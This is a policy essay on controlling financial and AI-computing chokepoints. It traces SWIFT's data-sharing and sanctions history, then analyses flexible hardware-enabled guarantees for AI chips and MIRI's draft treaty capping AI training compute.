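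The member institutions still own the company. According to SWIFT's website, shareholders elect its 25 directors, and the board's make-up is meant to reflect use of the network. Central banks from the G10, a group of rich economies, have overseen SWIFT since 1998. The National Bank of Belgium chairs their meetings because SWIFT is a Belgian company (National Bank of Belgium, 2024). The overseers work by consensus, and Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)* describes their plan for a Belgian law as a "legal backstop". They are mainly concerned with the network's security and reliability, which turned out to be a narrow remit.

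### Secret access after September 2001

In 1992 an intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks. It complied after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Treasury subpoenaed it. SWIFT was in a weak position to resist because it kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia.

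SWIFT negotiated some limits on what the Treasury could see, according to the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities. SWIFT's customers knew nothing about the arrangement until American newspapers revealed it in June 2006. The central banks that oversaw SWIFT had known since 2002 but considered the matter outside their remit and kept quiet.

Belgium's data protection authority, the Privacy Commission, examined the transfers in its *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006). It found that SWIFT had broken European privacy rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. Belgium's prime minister said that SWIFT was caught between American and European law, and that his government would not go to court to stop the transfers. The commission took a milder view in 2008, when it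 closed the case.

Europe could bargain over US access to SWIFT's European messages only after January 2010, when SWIFT stopped keeping a copy of them in the US and stored them only in Europe. The Treasury could then no longer obtain many of them without European cooperation. The European Parliament rejected an interim treaty on access that February. The European Commission (2010) then proposed a new treaty to allow the transfers to continue, and Parliament approved a revised version in July after negotiators added safeguards.

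### How the 2010 safeguards work

The European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) allows the Treasury to use the messages only against terrorism and its financing. The Treasury sends SWIFT a request for certain types of message and sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request shows why the data is necessary and is as narrow as possible. Once Europol approves, SWIFT must send the data.

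The Treasury then holds a large store of messages, most of them about people nobody suspects. To search it, an analyst must already have evidence that links the subject to terrorism, and must record the link. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can follow searches as they happen, demand more justification for them and block them. The Treasury must delete messages within five years unless a search has extracted them. Either side can suspend the agreement at once if the other breaks it.

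The European Parliament's *SWIFT implementation report* (2011) says that inspectors reviewing Europol's check found the first four American requests almost identical and too abstract to verify. US officials had given Europol's staff further reasons orally, and the inspectors could not find out what those reasons were. Sarah Ludford, a British member of the European Parliament, compared the arrangement to "putting the fox in charge of the chicken coop". Europol has a conflict of interest because it uses the results of the searches. In the three years to November 2021, it received almost half of the leads they produced.

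At about the same time, the EU's delegation to the first joint review concluded that the two sides had implemented all the relevant elements of the agreement. EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* (2011) notes that the delegation nevertheless recommended improving Europol's check. Europol began keeping written records of its legal advice and its reasons for each decision.

The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2019), later found that Europol managed the checks well overall but accepted some important claims without checking them. For example, Europol had not seen the Treasury's annual analysis of which countries and message types had been useful. Nobody checked that Europol and SWIFT had received the same request. The Treasury could have sent a narrow request to Europol and a broad one to SWIFT, by mistake or on purpose. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two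 copies would have exposed any difference.

Europol also doesn't see the messages or know how many SWIFT sends, its inspectors said (Statewatch, *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States*). In a later inspection, they described a "massive, regular, data transfer" that was hard to reconcile with narrow requests (Statewatch, *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement*).

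### Overseers who can block a search

The overseers have done better, partly because they see each search and can stop it. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers December 2018 to November 2021, when analysts ran 29,807 searches, or about 40 per working day. Three full-time overseers appointed by SWIFT and one from the European Commission checked every search within a working day. They questioned 697 and blocked 114 for being too broad. The Treasury passed on results only after the overseers had finished.

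Blocking one search in about 260 could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. The review team tried to find out by examining 20 searches itself, and found no breaches. That is a small sample. If 1% of all searches had broken the rules:

chance of finding at least one breach = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The team would therefore have missed the problem about four times out of five. The Treasury also withheld some details of the chosen searches because investigations were still under way.

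The review did find weaknesses in deletion. In 2020 the Treasury found that it had accidentally kept some raw data past the five-year limit while moving its storage. Analysts could not have searched this data, and the Treasury reported the error to SWIFT's auditors, who watched staff delete the data a week later. A more lasting problem involved messages that an analyst had opened for a few seconds and then dismissed. These counted as extracted, so the five-year limit did not apply to them. The Treasury was working on a fix, but the reviewers received no assurance that it would ever delete those messages.

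The agreement's safeguards cover only the official route to the data. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, suggested that the agency was reading SWIFT's traffic directly, which no overseer in the Treasury could have seen. The European Parliament passed its *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013) by 280 votes to 254, but only the Commission could start a suspension. Malmström (2013), in *Statement By Commissioner Malmström On The European Parliament's Resolution*, replied for the Commission that it had no indication of a violation and was waiting for further written assurances from Washington. Suspension, Europe's strongest remedy, thus depended on proof that the US government was best placed to withhold, and the agreement stayed in force.

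### From reading messages to disconnecting banks

| | Iran, 2012 | Iran, 2018 | Russia, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The EU, by binding regulation | SWIFT itself | The EU, by binding regulation |
| Main pressure on SWIFT | EU law, after threats of US sanctions | Threats of US sanctions, against the EU's wishes | EU law, agreed with the US and other allies |
| What the excluded turned to | Gold, barter and informal money changers | A European trade channel, then a link with Russia | Russia's own messaging network and smaller foreign banks |

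In January 2012 a private American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. Days later a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU, which had its own worries about the programme, banned messaging services for sanctioned Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". Reconnection became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks, and most of the banks regained access in 2016 under the resulting deal.

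President Trump withdrew the US from that deal in 2018, while the EU wanted to keep it. The US government threatened SWIFT with sanctions again, and in November SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks without any order from Europe. It said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. That explanation was useful to SWIFT because an EU regulation forbade European firms to comply with the American sanctions.

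Britain, France and Germany created a company called INSTEX so that their firms could trade with Iran without sending money across the border. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. The payment channel worked, but few firms were willing to join because companies with business in the US did not want to risk that business for the Iranian market.

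Russia had more time to prepare, because Western politicians had suggested disconnecting it in 2014, after it seized Crimea. Its central bank then began building a messaging network, SPFS. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SPFS could carry payment messages inside the country but had few foreign members. The EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks from 12 March and added others later, including Sberbank, the country's largest. It left Gazprombank connected at first because European companies were still paying for Russian gas.

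NCBA CLUSA's *Did you know SWIFT is a cooperative?* describes long queues of Russians withdrawing cash the day after the announcement. The allies had announced action against the central bank's reserves at the same time, so SWIFT was only part of the cause. SPFS kept domestic messages moving and gained foreign members. In 2024 the EU banned European firms outside Russia from connecting to it, and the US warned foreign banks that joining could bring sanctions. China has its own payment system for the yuan, but many banks that use it still rely on SWIFT for messages.

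### Farrell and Newman's theory and its weak points

Farrell and Newman argue that a few governments could do this to a network that thousands of banks owned because global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs. This happens because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal or physical power over a hub can collect information as it passes through, an ability they call the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone. The state can also cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

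A state also needs suitable laws and agencies. Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT with the internet, where the US could legally demand foreigners' data from American technology companies but had few powers to make those companies exclude other countries. The US also believed that an open internet served its interests. The EU had legal power over SWIFT but no agency like the one that runs US sanctions, and it rarely used that power until the US pressed it to. Where there is no hub, as in the oil market, a state can use neither effect.

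The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs appeared. The record so far favours Farrell and Newman, since SWIFT is still dominant after almost half a century. But Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term. They don't say how long that is, so it is hard to know what evidence would prove them wrong.

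The 2018 exclusion is a more direct problem for Farrell and Newman's framework, which implies that the US and its allies can use SWIFT as a chokepoint "so long as they agree". They did not agree in 2018, and SWIFT suspended the banks anyway, most likely because its member banks needed access to the dollar, which the US controls. That fits the general idea of hubs, but it means that looking only at who has legal power over one hub can badly underestimate a state that controls another.

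The theory also explains how a state can hurt its targets better than it explains whether they will change their policies. Iran negotiated after 2012, when oil sanctions were also hurting it, but it expanded its nuclear programme after 2018. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine years after its banks lost access to SWIFT. Farrell and Newman describe their two case studies as a test of plausibility, and cases in which a state gained control of a hub cannot show how often such control changes a government's policy.

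### The same two powers over chips

A record of chip locations would give its holder the panopticon effect, and control over a licence that chips need in order to run would give the chokepoint effect. An operator can have the record without the licence, as Nvidia does now, but whoever controls licences will usually have some record too, because they need to know which chips to renew.

Under the treaty on its data, SWIFT sends batches of messages to Washington, and Europe then depends on overseers inside an American department to check the searches. A chip operator could limit surveillance by keeping the register itself and answering only single questions, such as whether a chip with a given serial number was in its permitted country last week. No agency would then hold a copy that it could search for other purposes. Four overseers could check every SWIFT search because there were only about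 40 a day. Overseers could also check every question investigators asked about chips, but not millions of automatic location checks.

Shared ownership would protect the operator less than it seems. Suppose cloud companies from 40 countries owned the operator and elected its board. If the US threatened to stop selling chips to any company whose representative voted to keep a certain customer's licences running, most directors would probably give in, as SWIFT did in 2018. Putting the headquarters in Geneva wouldn't make much difference. The operator's rules would have to give the decision to a tribunal like the one suggested earlier instead of the board.

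A bank that loses access to SWIFT still has its buildings, staff and domestic customers, whereas a chip with an expired licence does nothing. The US can already block sales of new chips under its export laws, but a licence would extend that threat to chips a buyer has already paid for.

### Would fear of exclusion help rival chip makers?

Buyers who fear a shutdown have a reason to look for chips that nobody abroad can stop. How strong that reason is depends on the price. Suppose a cloud company in the Gulf plans to buy 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. A supplier whose chips need no licence charges 20% more for the same computing power. If a shutdown would make the licensed chips worthless:

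break-even chance of a shutdown = extra cost ÷ loss = $60 million ÷ $300 million = 20%

A buyer who sees a 5% chance of losing the chips would still choose the licensed ones, but would switch if the rival's premium fell to 3%. A shutdown late in the chips' life would cost less than $300 million, but lost customers would add to the damage, so the real threshold could be higher or lower. Fear of a shutdown matters most when a rival has nearly caught up. A location record gives buyers less reason to switch, because it doesn't put installed chips at risk.

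SWIFT's history is an imperfect guide to how quickly a rival chip supply would develop. Russia could build its own messaging system, SPFS, fairly quickly, but could not make foreign banks use it. A good AI chip is far harder to build, but a company can use one without waiting for thousands of others to do the same. Nvidia has some of SWIFT's advantage because so many programmers write for its software, but a large developer can pay engineers to adapt its own programs. A rival chip supply would therefore probably take longer to build than SPFS did, but attract customers more easily once it existed.

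China is the closest test case. When the US cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips, according to Farrell and Newman. But Beijing had already set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, so fear of being cut off was not the only cause. Since 2018 the US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese regulators have voiced distrust of Nvidia's products. Licensing would give Beijing another argument for its existing policy of relying less on foreign chips.

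The effect would probably be larger in countries that can still choose, such as Malaysia or the Gulf states. Their orders could give Chinese chip makers the foreign revenue and experience they lack, but only if those companies had chips to spare after supplying China. To discourage such purchases, the US agency BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to design or make them. A buyer might obey that warning for years and still order a few Chinese chips as insurance. Russia's network was similarly limited in 2022, but it kept domestic payments moving.

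## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: chip rules that no single government could change

SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018 because one government could pressure the people who ran it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are an attempt to prevent any one government from having that kind of influence over AI chips. A small processor, sealed in with each AI chip, would check the chip's work against a published ruleset, and it would accept a new ruleset only if several governments had signed it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) present the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

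David Dalrymple, a co-author of that report, originally imagined chips that would enforce international rules without sending any information back. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. By April 2025 the group had concluded that early versions probably could not work that way, because inspectors would have to examine some of the chips, which would require a register, and many rules would be too vague for a chip to check by itself.

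### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The added processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. If sensors detect someone trying to open it, the device erases its secret keys, and some versions would also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

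A simpler enclosure would only show signs of tampering, as a seal does. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider this enough to verify past work, because an owner who broke many seals would be found out. It is not enough to enforce rules on future work, because an owner who no longer cared about being caught could break the seals and carry on.

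To check a limit on training, the guarantee processors would keep signed receipts. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁵ operations, and three groups of chips contribute to one model:

total = 4 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 10²⁴ + 2 × 10²⁴ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The developer could then send a verifier a signed statement that the total was below the ceiling, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If the chips also enforced the ceiling, they would block any step that took the run past it. Receipts could also show that a data centre had not hosted a secret training run, if the receipts for permitted jobs accounted for its whole capacity.

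This method cannot enforce every rule. A chip cannot detect whether someone searching software for weaknesses intends to fix or exploit them. A developer might also get around the ceiling by training several models separately, each below it, and combining them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single large model, so lowering the ceiling somewhat might compensate.

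The update procedure determines who controls the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a basic design in which the factory installs the public keys of a few "approvers", probably major states or blocs. Every approver must sign a rule change. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid version locks down. This forces owners to install new rules, but it would also let one approver stop every chip by refusing to sign anything. To prevent this, a majority of approvers could extend the current version when they cannot all agree on a new one.

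### What exists so far

According to *Can hardware save us from software*, an undated LessWrong post, an early FlexHEG prototype worked in a demonstration in November 2024. That month, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute gave FlexHEG projects about $4 million. The post adds that the technology was not ready for deployment and that no FlexHEG projects were active. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measured a chip's power use from outside, and measuring power is much easier than reading the chip's data.

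Related security technology has made more progress. According to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026), the cloud company Corvex says it was running encrypted computing across several Nvidia B200 chips at close to normal speed in March 2026. This partly provides the multi-chip support that was missing in 2024, but such a system contains only eight GPUs. The enclosure that could withstand an attack by a state and the software that could check a very large training run are still designs.

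The 2025 reports aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Their own estimate of the time needed makes that target look unrealistic for a component built into the chip:

time to add it to all leading designs + time for older chips to fall out of use = (1 to 4 years) + (2.7 to 3.9 years) = 3.7 to 7.9 years

A manufacturer that began work in January 2027 would finish the transition between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. Adding a component to existing servers would be faster. Petrie and Aarne's most promising candidate is a replacement for the network card, which carries all traffic between servers. Another company might be able to build this replacement. But an owner could detach it more easily, so it would depend more on the enclosure.

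The reports also expected American export rules to create demand. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required strong physical security in some foreign data centres, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Chip Security Act would create some demand for location checks, but almost none for an enclosure or a shared ruleset.

### How rivals could come to trust the same hardware

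China would not accept a sealed American component in its data centres just because Washington promised that it was harmless, and the United States would not accept a Chinese one. The reports describe how an international body could build up trust gradually:

1. Governments adopt a temporary standard based on security features that data centres already have.
2. They give each other's experts the design documents and source code.
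3. The experts review the design together. Its designers have to justify every choice, and the reviewers investigate any that seems to serve a hidden purpose. States that still distrust the result can design a new component jointly.
4. Laboratories take sample devices apart, photograph the circuits in detail and compare them with the documents. They also attack some samples to confirm that the tamper response works.
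5. Inspectors monitor the factories with cameras and resident staff from each major bloc. Finished devices go to randomly chosen laboratories and then to randomly chosen customers, so that a saboteur cannot steer a faulty batch to a particular buyer.
6. The body registers AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines, and sends inspectors to a random selection of them.

The register would also have to cover powerful chips without the component, because a state could otherwise collect older ones and train a forbidden model on them. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find most of these chips, since a few large companies own them and already keep records for export control. Gaming chips could probably stay exempt.

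Two of these steps would give the body considerable power. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking some factory machines to the approved design, so that making a different one would need permission from the body's representative. A slow or biased representative could then delay a competitor's new product. The register would show where the world's AI computing power is, which carries the dangers described for Iran's nuclear sites and SWIFT's records. Aarne and Petrie hope that a mature system could leave most chips untracked, but only once the enclosures needed no inspection.

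### Three kinds of agreement

The hardware could support three kinds of agreement, which would give governments very different powers.

| Agreement | Who could stop whose computing | What happens if a member withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Nobody, through the chip; members could punish a violator in other ways, such as refusing to sell it chips | Its chips keep running without limits, but it no longer proves what they do, and the others may stop complying too |
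| Ruleset enforced by the chips | The approvers together could restrict everyone's chips | The rules still bind its existing chips; it can escape gradually by making new chips without the component |
| Discretionary enforcement, added to either | Whoever issues licences could stop a particular owner's chips | If it can issue valid licences alone, its chips keep running; otherwise they stop when their licences expire |

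Verification gives governments the least new power. Aarne and Petrie point out that chip owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. That freedom would not help a small country much if refusing meant losing its chip supply, but a government that wanted to punish the country could already withhold chips.

If a state withdraws from a shared ruleset and keeps its signing key to itself, the remaining approvers can extend the current version but can't amend it for as long as the chips last. Every rule change still needs the departed state's signature, including an update that would remove it from the list of approvers. The members could agree in advance on a way to remove an approver without its consent, but the others could then use the same procedure against a member that had not left, so its veto would no longer protect it.

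If each government licenses the chips on its own territory, it can shut down a newspaper's servers or a political opponent's company by refusing a licence. Aarne and Petrie describe a safer version in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But any one of those states could also keep a smuggler's chips running against the wishes of all the others.

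Discretionary licences have a use that fixed rules lack. A government might claim that 5,000 chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre. If the other members could see that nobody had renewed those chips' licences, they could accept the loss without finding the chips. But proving that nobody has issued a licence is harder than proving that somebody has.

### Which agreement would last?

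Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to ask when breaking an agreement would pay. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and count losing the race and a catastrophe both as 0. Keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as:

value of winning the race × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to break the agreement wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, so even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. The model also assigns defeat by a rival the same value as a catastrophe that harms everyone. Aarne and Petrie accept that this is unrealistic and can understate the temptation to cheat.

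The model is still useful for comparing the two kinds of agreement. Under verification only, a bloc that caught its rival cheating could respond immediately, because its own chips would be unrestricted. Under an enforced ruleset, its chips would still be bound by the rules its rival had evaded. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification agreement would probably be more stable, and they have doubts about FlexHEG's most distinctive feature, a ruleset that no government can change alone.

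However, if a verification agreement collapsed, every member could redirect all its chips to forbidden training on the same day. A ruleset would slow that down and give other governments time to react. It would also bind a terrorist group that stole chips and had no interest in proving compliance.

### The safeguards against three threats

The table shows how well each measure proposed in the reports would keep governments from abusing the system if a majority outvoted a minority, a government seized chips on its soil, or only one party knew about a flaw.

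| Safeguard | Hostile majority | Seizure | Hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approvers must sign rule changes | Protects each approver | No help | The party that knows the flaw can veto its repair |
| A majority can extend current rules | Keeps one holdout from stopping every chip, but two of three could squeeze the third | Seized chips keep running too | The flawed version keeps running |
| Baseline ruleset that always allows small-scale computing | Preserves some computing for the minority | Preserves the same for the seizing government | Hard to repair if the flaw is in the baseline |
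| Limits on what future rules may contain | Would help greatly, but probably infeasible at first | No help | A mistake in the limits could be permanent |
| Self-disabling enclosure | No help | Main protection | Fails if the flaw is in the enclosure |
| Open design and joint review | Makes an abusive rule easier to spot | Little help, and attackers can study the design too | Main protection |
| Licence valid with any one of several signatures | All signatories must refuse before a chip stops | Useless if the seizing government is a signatory | No help |

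Aarne and Petrie also want members to write into their laws, or even their constitutions, that the system serves only international security. They would exempt personal phones and computers from enforcement. Both measures would limit the system's reach, but a government that decided to break the agreement could change its own laws.

### Two blocs, five smaller states and a vote

Suppose two rival blocs, North and South, have three votes each, and five smaller states have one each. A rule change needs eight of the 11 votes. North proposes a rule that would slow down a type of chip used mainly in South, and calls it a safety measure. It offers the smaller states cheap computing in return for their support. All five accept, so the rule passes by eight votes to three. South's chips slow down at the next update, and South cannot keep the old version because it will expire.

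Aarne and Petrie foresaw this kind of collusion, but their formula for preventing it is one vote short. They write that a state can block a change if it holds at least *n* − *k* votes, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number needed to pass a change. South holds 11 − 8 = 3 votes, but the other eight are enough to pass the change. To block it, South would need a fourth vote, or the threshold would have to rise to nine.

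Suppose the members instead use the approver system, with one signature each for North, South and the smaller states as a group. South refuses to sign, which blocks the abusive rule. North and the smaller states extend the current version, so everyone's chips keep running as before. The veto protects the smaller states less well because they share one signature. If three of the five can decide how to use it, the other two have no veto.

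On 1 February engineers discover a fault. When a developer splits a training run in a certain way, the chips lose count of the operations, and the ceiling stops working. A repair is ready the next day. North and the smaller states sign it, but South demands that North first lift its export restrictions. The current version expires on 31 March, which leaves two options:

- North and the smaller states extend it, and every chip keeps running with a fault that everyone now knows how to exploit.
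- They let it expire, and chips lock down around the world, including those that run hospitals' and banks' software.

Both options are bad for North, so South can demand large concessions before it signs. If South had already been exploiting the fault in secret, it would have even less reason to sign. Under the eight-vote rule, the repair would have passed on 2 February with the same eight votes that passed the abusive rule. The chips cannot distinguish the repair from the abusive rule because they check only who signed an update.

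Petrie and Aarne's design can require different signatures for different kinds of update, which suggests a compromise. Two of the three approvers could issue an emergency update that lasted 30 days, and only a unanimous vote could make it permanent. The guarantee processor would have to block a second emergency update for some time after the first, or North could renew the same one every month. North could still disguise its abusive rule as a repair, but the rule would slow South's chips for a month instead of indefinitely. South might accept that risk in exchange for quick repairs to faults that North could exploit.

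The rule for extending a ruleset needs similar care, because if one signature were enough, South could agree to a stricter ruleset and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that blocks conflicting signatures, but they leave the details to future research.

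### A government that seizes the chips

Under a verification agreement, a government that took over a foreign company's data centre with 10,000 FlexHEG chips could use them without limits. The other members would notice that the reports had stopped, but could respond only by imposing sanctions or ending the agreement.

If the seized chips enforced a ruleset, the government could use them only within the rules, as long as the enclosures held. Voting rights would not help the company, since the ruleset limits what the chips compute, not who profits from them. A licence system could stop the chips only if the government could not sign licences itself and other members had the right to refuse a renewal, which is the power that foreign buyers fear most.

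The enclosure would be hardest to protect against a government attacker. A government with 10,000 chips could destroy 100 while learning to open the enclosure, then use the same method on the rest. Seals and cameras would be useless, because the government could bar the inspectors who check them. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against attackers this strong as an open problem. Even if the enclosure were perfect, the government could still use the chips for any permitted work, or make unrestricted ones if it had its own factory.

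### A flaw that only one side knows about

Someone could hide a flaw in the design, add one at the factory, or find an accidental one and keep it secret. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Joint review makes this harder because each designer has to explain every unusual choice to experts from a rival state. It will probably work better for software and circuit logic, which mathematicians can check formally, than for the physical enclosure.

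Destructive testing is aimed at sabotage in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in 1,000. If an attacker compromised *n* devices:

chance that at least one is examined = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Compromised devices | Chance that testers examine at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

Sampling offers good protection against someone secretly training a very large model, because that would take many thousands of compromised chips. It offers less protection against theft of a finished model, which might take only one compromised chip. Sampling also would not reveal a flaw in the shared design, because every device would have the flaw and every photograph would match the documents.

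The worst case for a shared ruleset is a software flaw that lets one bloc free large numbers of its chips from the rules at once. That bloc would be the only one not bound by the rules, and if it were an approver, it could also veto the repair. Aarne and Petrie accept that this possibility alone might make an enforced ruleset unacceptable to major states. If the chips were used only for verification, the same flaw would let a bloc send false reports, but its rivals would at least have unrestricted chips when they found out.

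States that could not agree on one design might use two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and have the chip lock down if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then cheat alone, and outsiders would be safe as long as the blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie think a rise in cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price would be bearable. But the arrangement would also create a new danger, because either bloc could build in a secret trigger that made its processor give a wrong answer, locking down every chip that received the trigger.

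### Would it widen access to chips?

Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that the component would help countries get chips and models that suppliers now withhold, whereas most of these worries assume it would take something away from a buyer. They compare AI to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers hesitated because they could not tell how far a car had been driven. If a data centre could prove where its chips were and what safeguards its models used, a supplier would have less reason to refuse a sale.

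A country that buys FlexHEG chips could also receive AI models from foreign developers. Under what the reports call controlled deployment, a developer could send a model to the country's chips in encrypted form. The country could use the model privately and the developer could not take it back, but nobody could copy it or remove its safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Hardware backed compute governance* describes an earlier experiment that demonstrated part of this with a secure area inside Intel processors, but the system was too slow for practical use and remained vulnerable to some hardware attacks.

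The argument is convincing only if the supplier's sole concern is misuse. Governments also restrict chips to keep an economic lead or gain leverage in trade talks, and proof of good behaviour would not remove those motives. The same component could make access less secure, because a supplier that controlled the updates could tighten the rules after the sale. The buyer would be better off only if it had a say in the updates, or if the chips verified claims without enforcing anything.

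Ammann and Dalrymple have a stake in the idea, since both helped write the first FlexHEG report. They do not expect the market to build the technology in time, because no company has the right combination of skills and incentives. Their essay, published by the think tank IFP, proposes a three-year open research programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that industry would then have to turn into a product. The sum is small, roughly the price of 1,000 AI chips at the $30,000 assumed earlier. Even a failed programme would show how well an enclosure can resist a serious attack.

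### Heim's case for restraint

In his 2024 blog post *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, Lennart Heim, a researcher who has long supported governing AI through computing power, argued for tempering enthusiasm about on-chip mechanisms. Heim wants designers to decide what assurance they need, and against whom, before they choose a mechanism. As with any policy based on computing power, even excellent hardware controls on the largest clusters will protect against less as algorithms improve.

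Aarne and Petrie's partial answer is that better algorithms usually also help the developers with the most chips, so the most capable models should still come from the largest clusters. Those developers could also use their lead to build defences before others caught up. This argument supports rules for the most advanced models, but it does little to address older capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands. Petrie and colleagues expect FlexHEGs to govern only the most compute-intensive AI.

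Heim's question about the intended opponent is harder to answer with a single design. A company that might exaggerate its safety tests has customers and a reputation to lose, so a seal and a signed receipt could be enough. A state that has seized a data centre has no such concerns, and guarding against it would justify the expensive enclosure. For rules within one country, Petrie and Aarne accept that a cloud provider could do much of the checking, because the government and the developer might both trust it. Their case for FlexHEG depends on there being rivals with no intermediary they both trust. Even for these rivals, Petrie and colleagues recommend keeping on-site inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work available, since governments could start many of these sooner.

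## A treaty body for AI computing power: enforcement against concentration of power

A shared ruleset such as FlexHEG's would still need somebody to inspect data centres, decide whether a state had cheated and act on the finding. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty that gives most of this work to a new international body, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They think artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every kind of thinking, could wipe out humanity and that developers are not on track to make it safe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already made a similar proposal.

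No government has adopted the draft. Its drafters call its numbers best guesses, and they say in the notes to an online version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, that they are not well versed in international law. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a staged path that would start with joint promises and advance notice of large training runs. The draft is useful here because it assigns nearly every power that a treaty body would have.

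### What the draft would limit

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
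| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Under the ceiling, their owners could keep running these models but could not improve them much. A ceiling of 10²⁴ is strict even among such proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for verifying AI agreements, four of which set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

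Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. At about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for each chip, a smaller cluster would take too long to break the ban:

time to reach the ceiling = 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

Governments would have 120 days to collect the larger clusters and register every chip in them. The treaty body would approve each transfer of AI chips and monitor the factories that make them, and its governing council could cap annual chip production. The draft would also ban research that makes training much cheaper or AI chips more efficient. To enforce that ban, officials could interview researchers who used to work in the field and track their employment.

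### A council of two governments

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, and MIRI's *Summary* says the Council might "initially and perhaps ultimately" consist of only those two. It could act only when all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, but any Council member could veto its decisions.

| Power | Who would hold it under the draft |
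|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The Technical Body proposes technical changes; the Council can veto them and can amend the whole treaty |
| Holding the keys | The Council, if chips get remote off-switches, which the draft allows |
| Taking the measurements | The Technical Body, with inspectors and intelligence agencies from the US and China |
| Keeping the records | The Technical Body, which must pass everything to the US and China |
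| Judging violations | The Council |
| Imposing penalties | The Council can demand that a state give up chips; any member state can act by itself, in the last resort with force |

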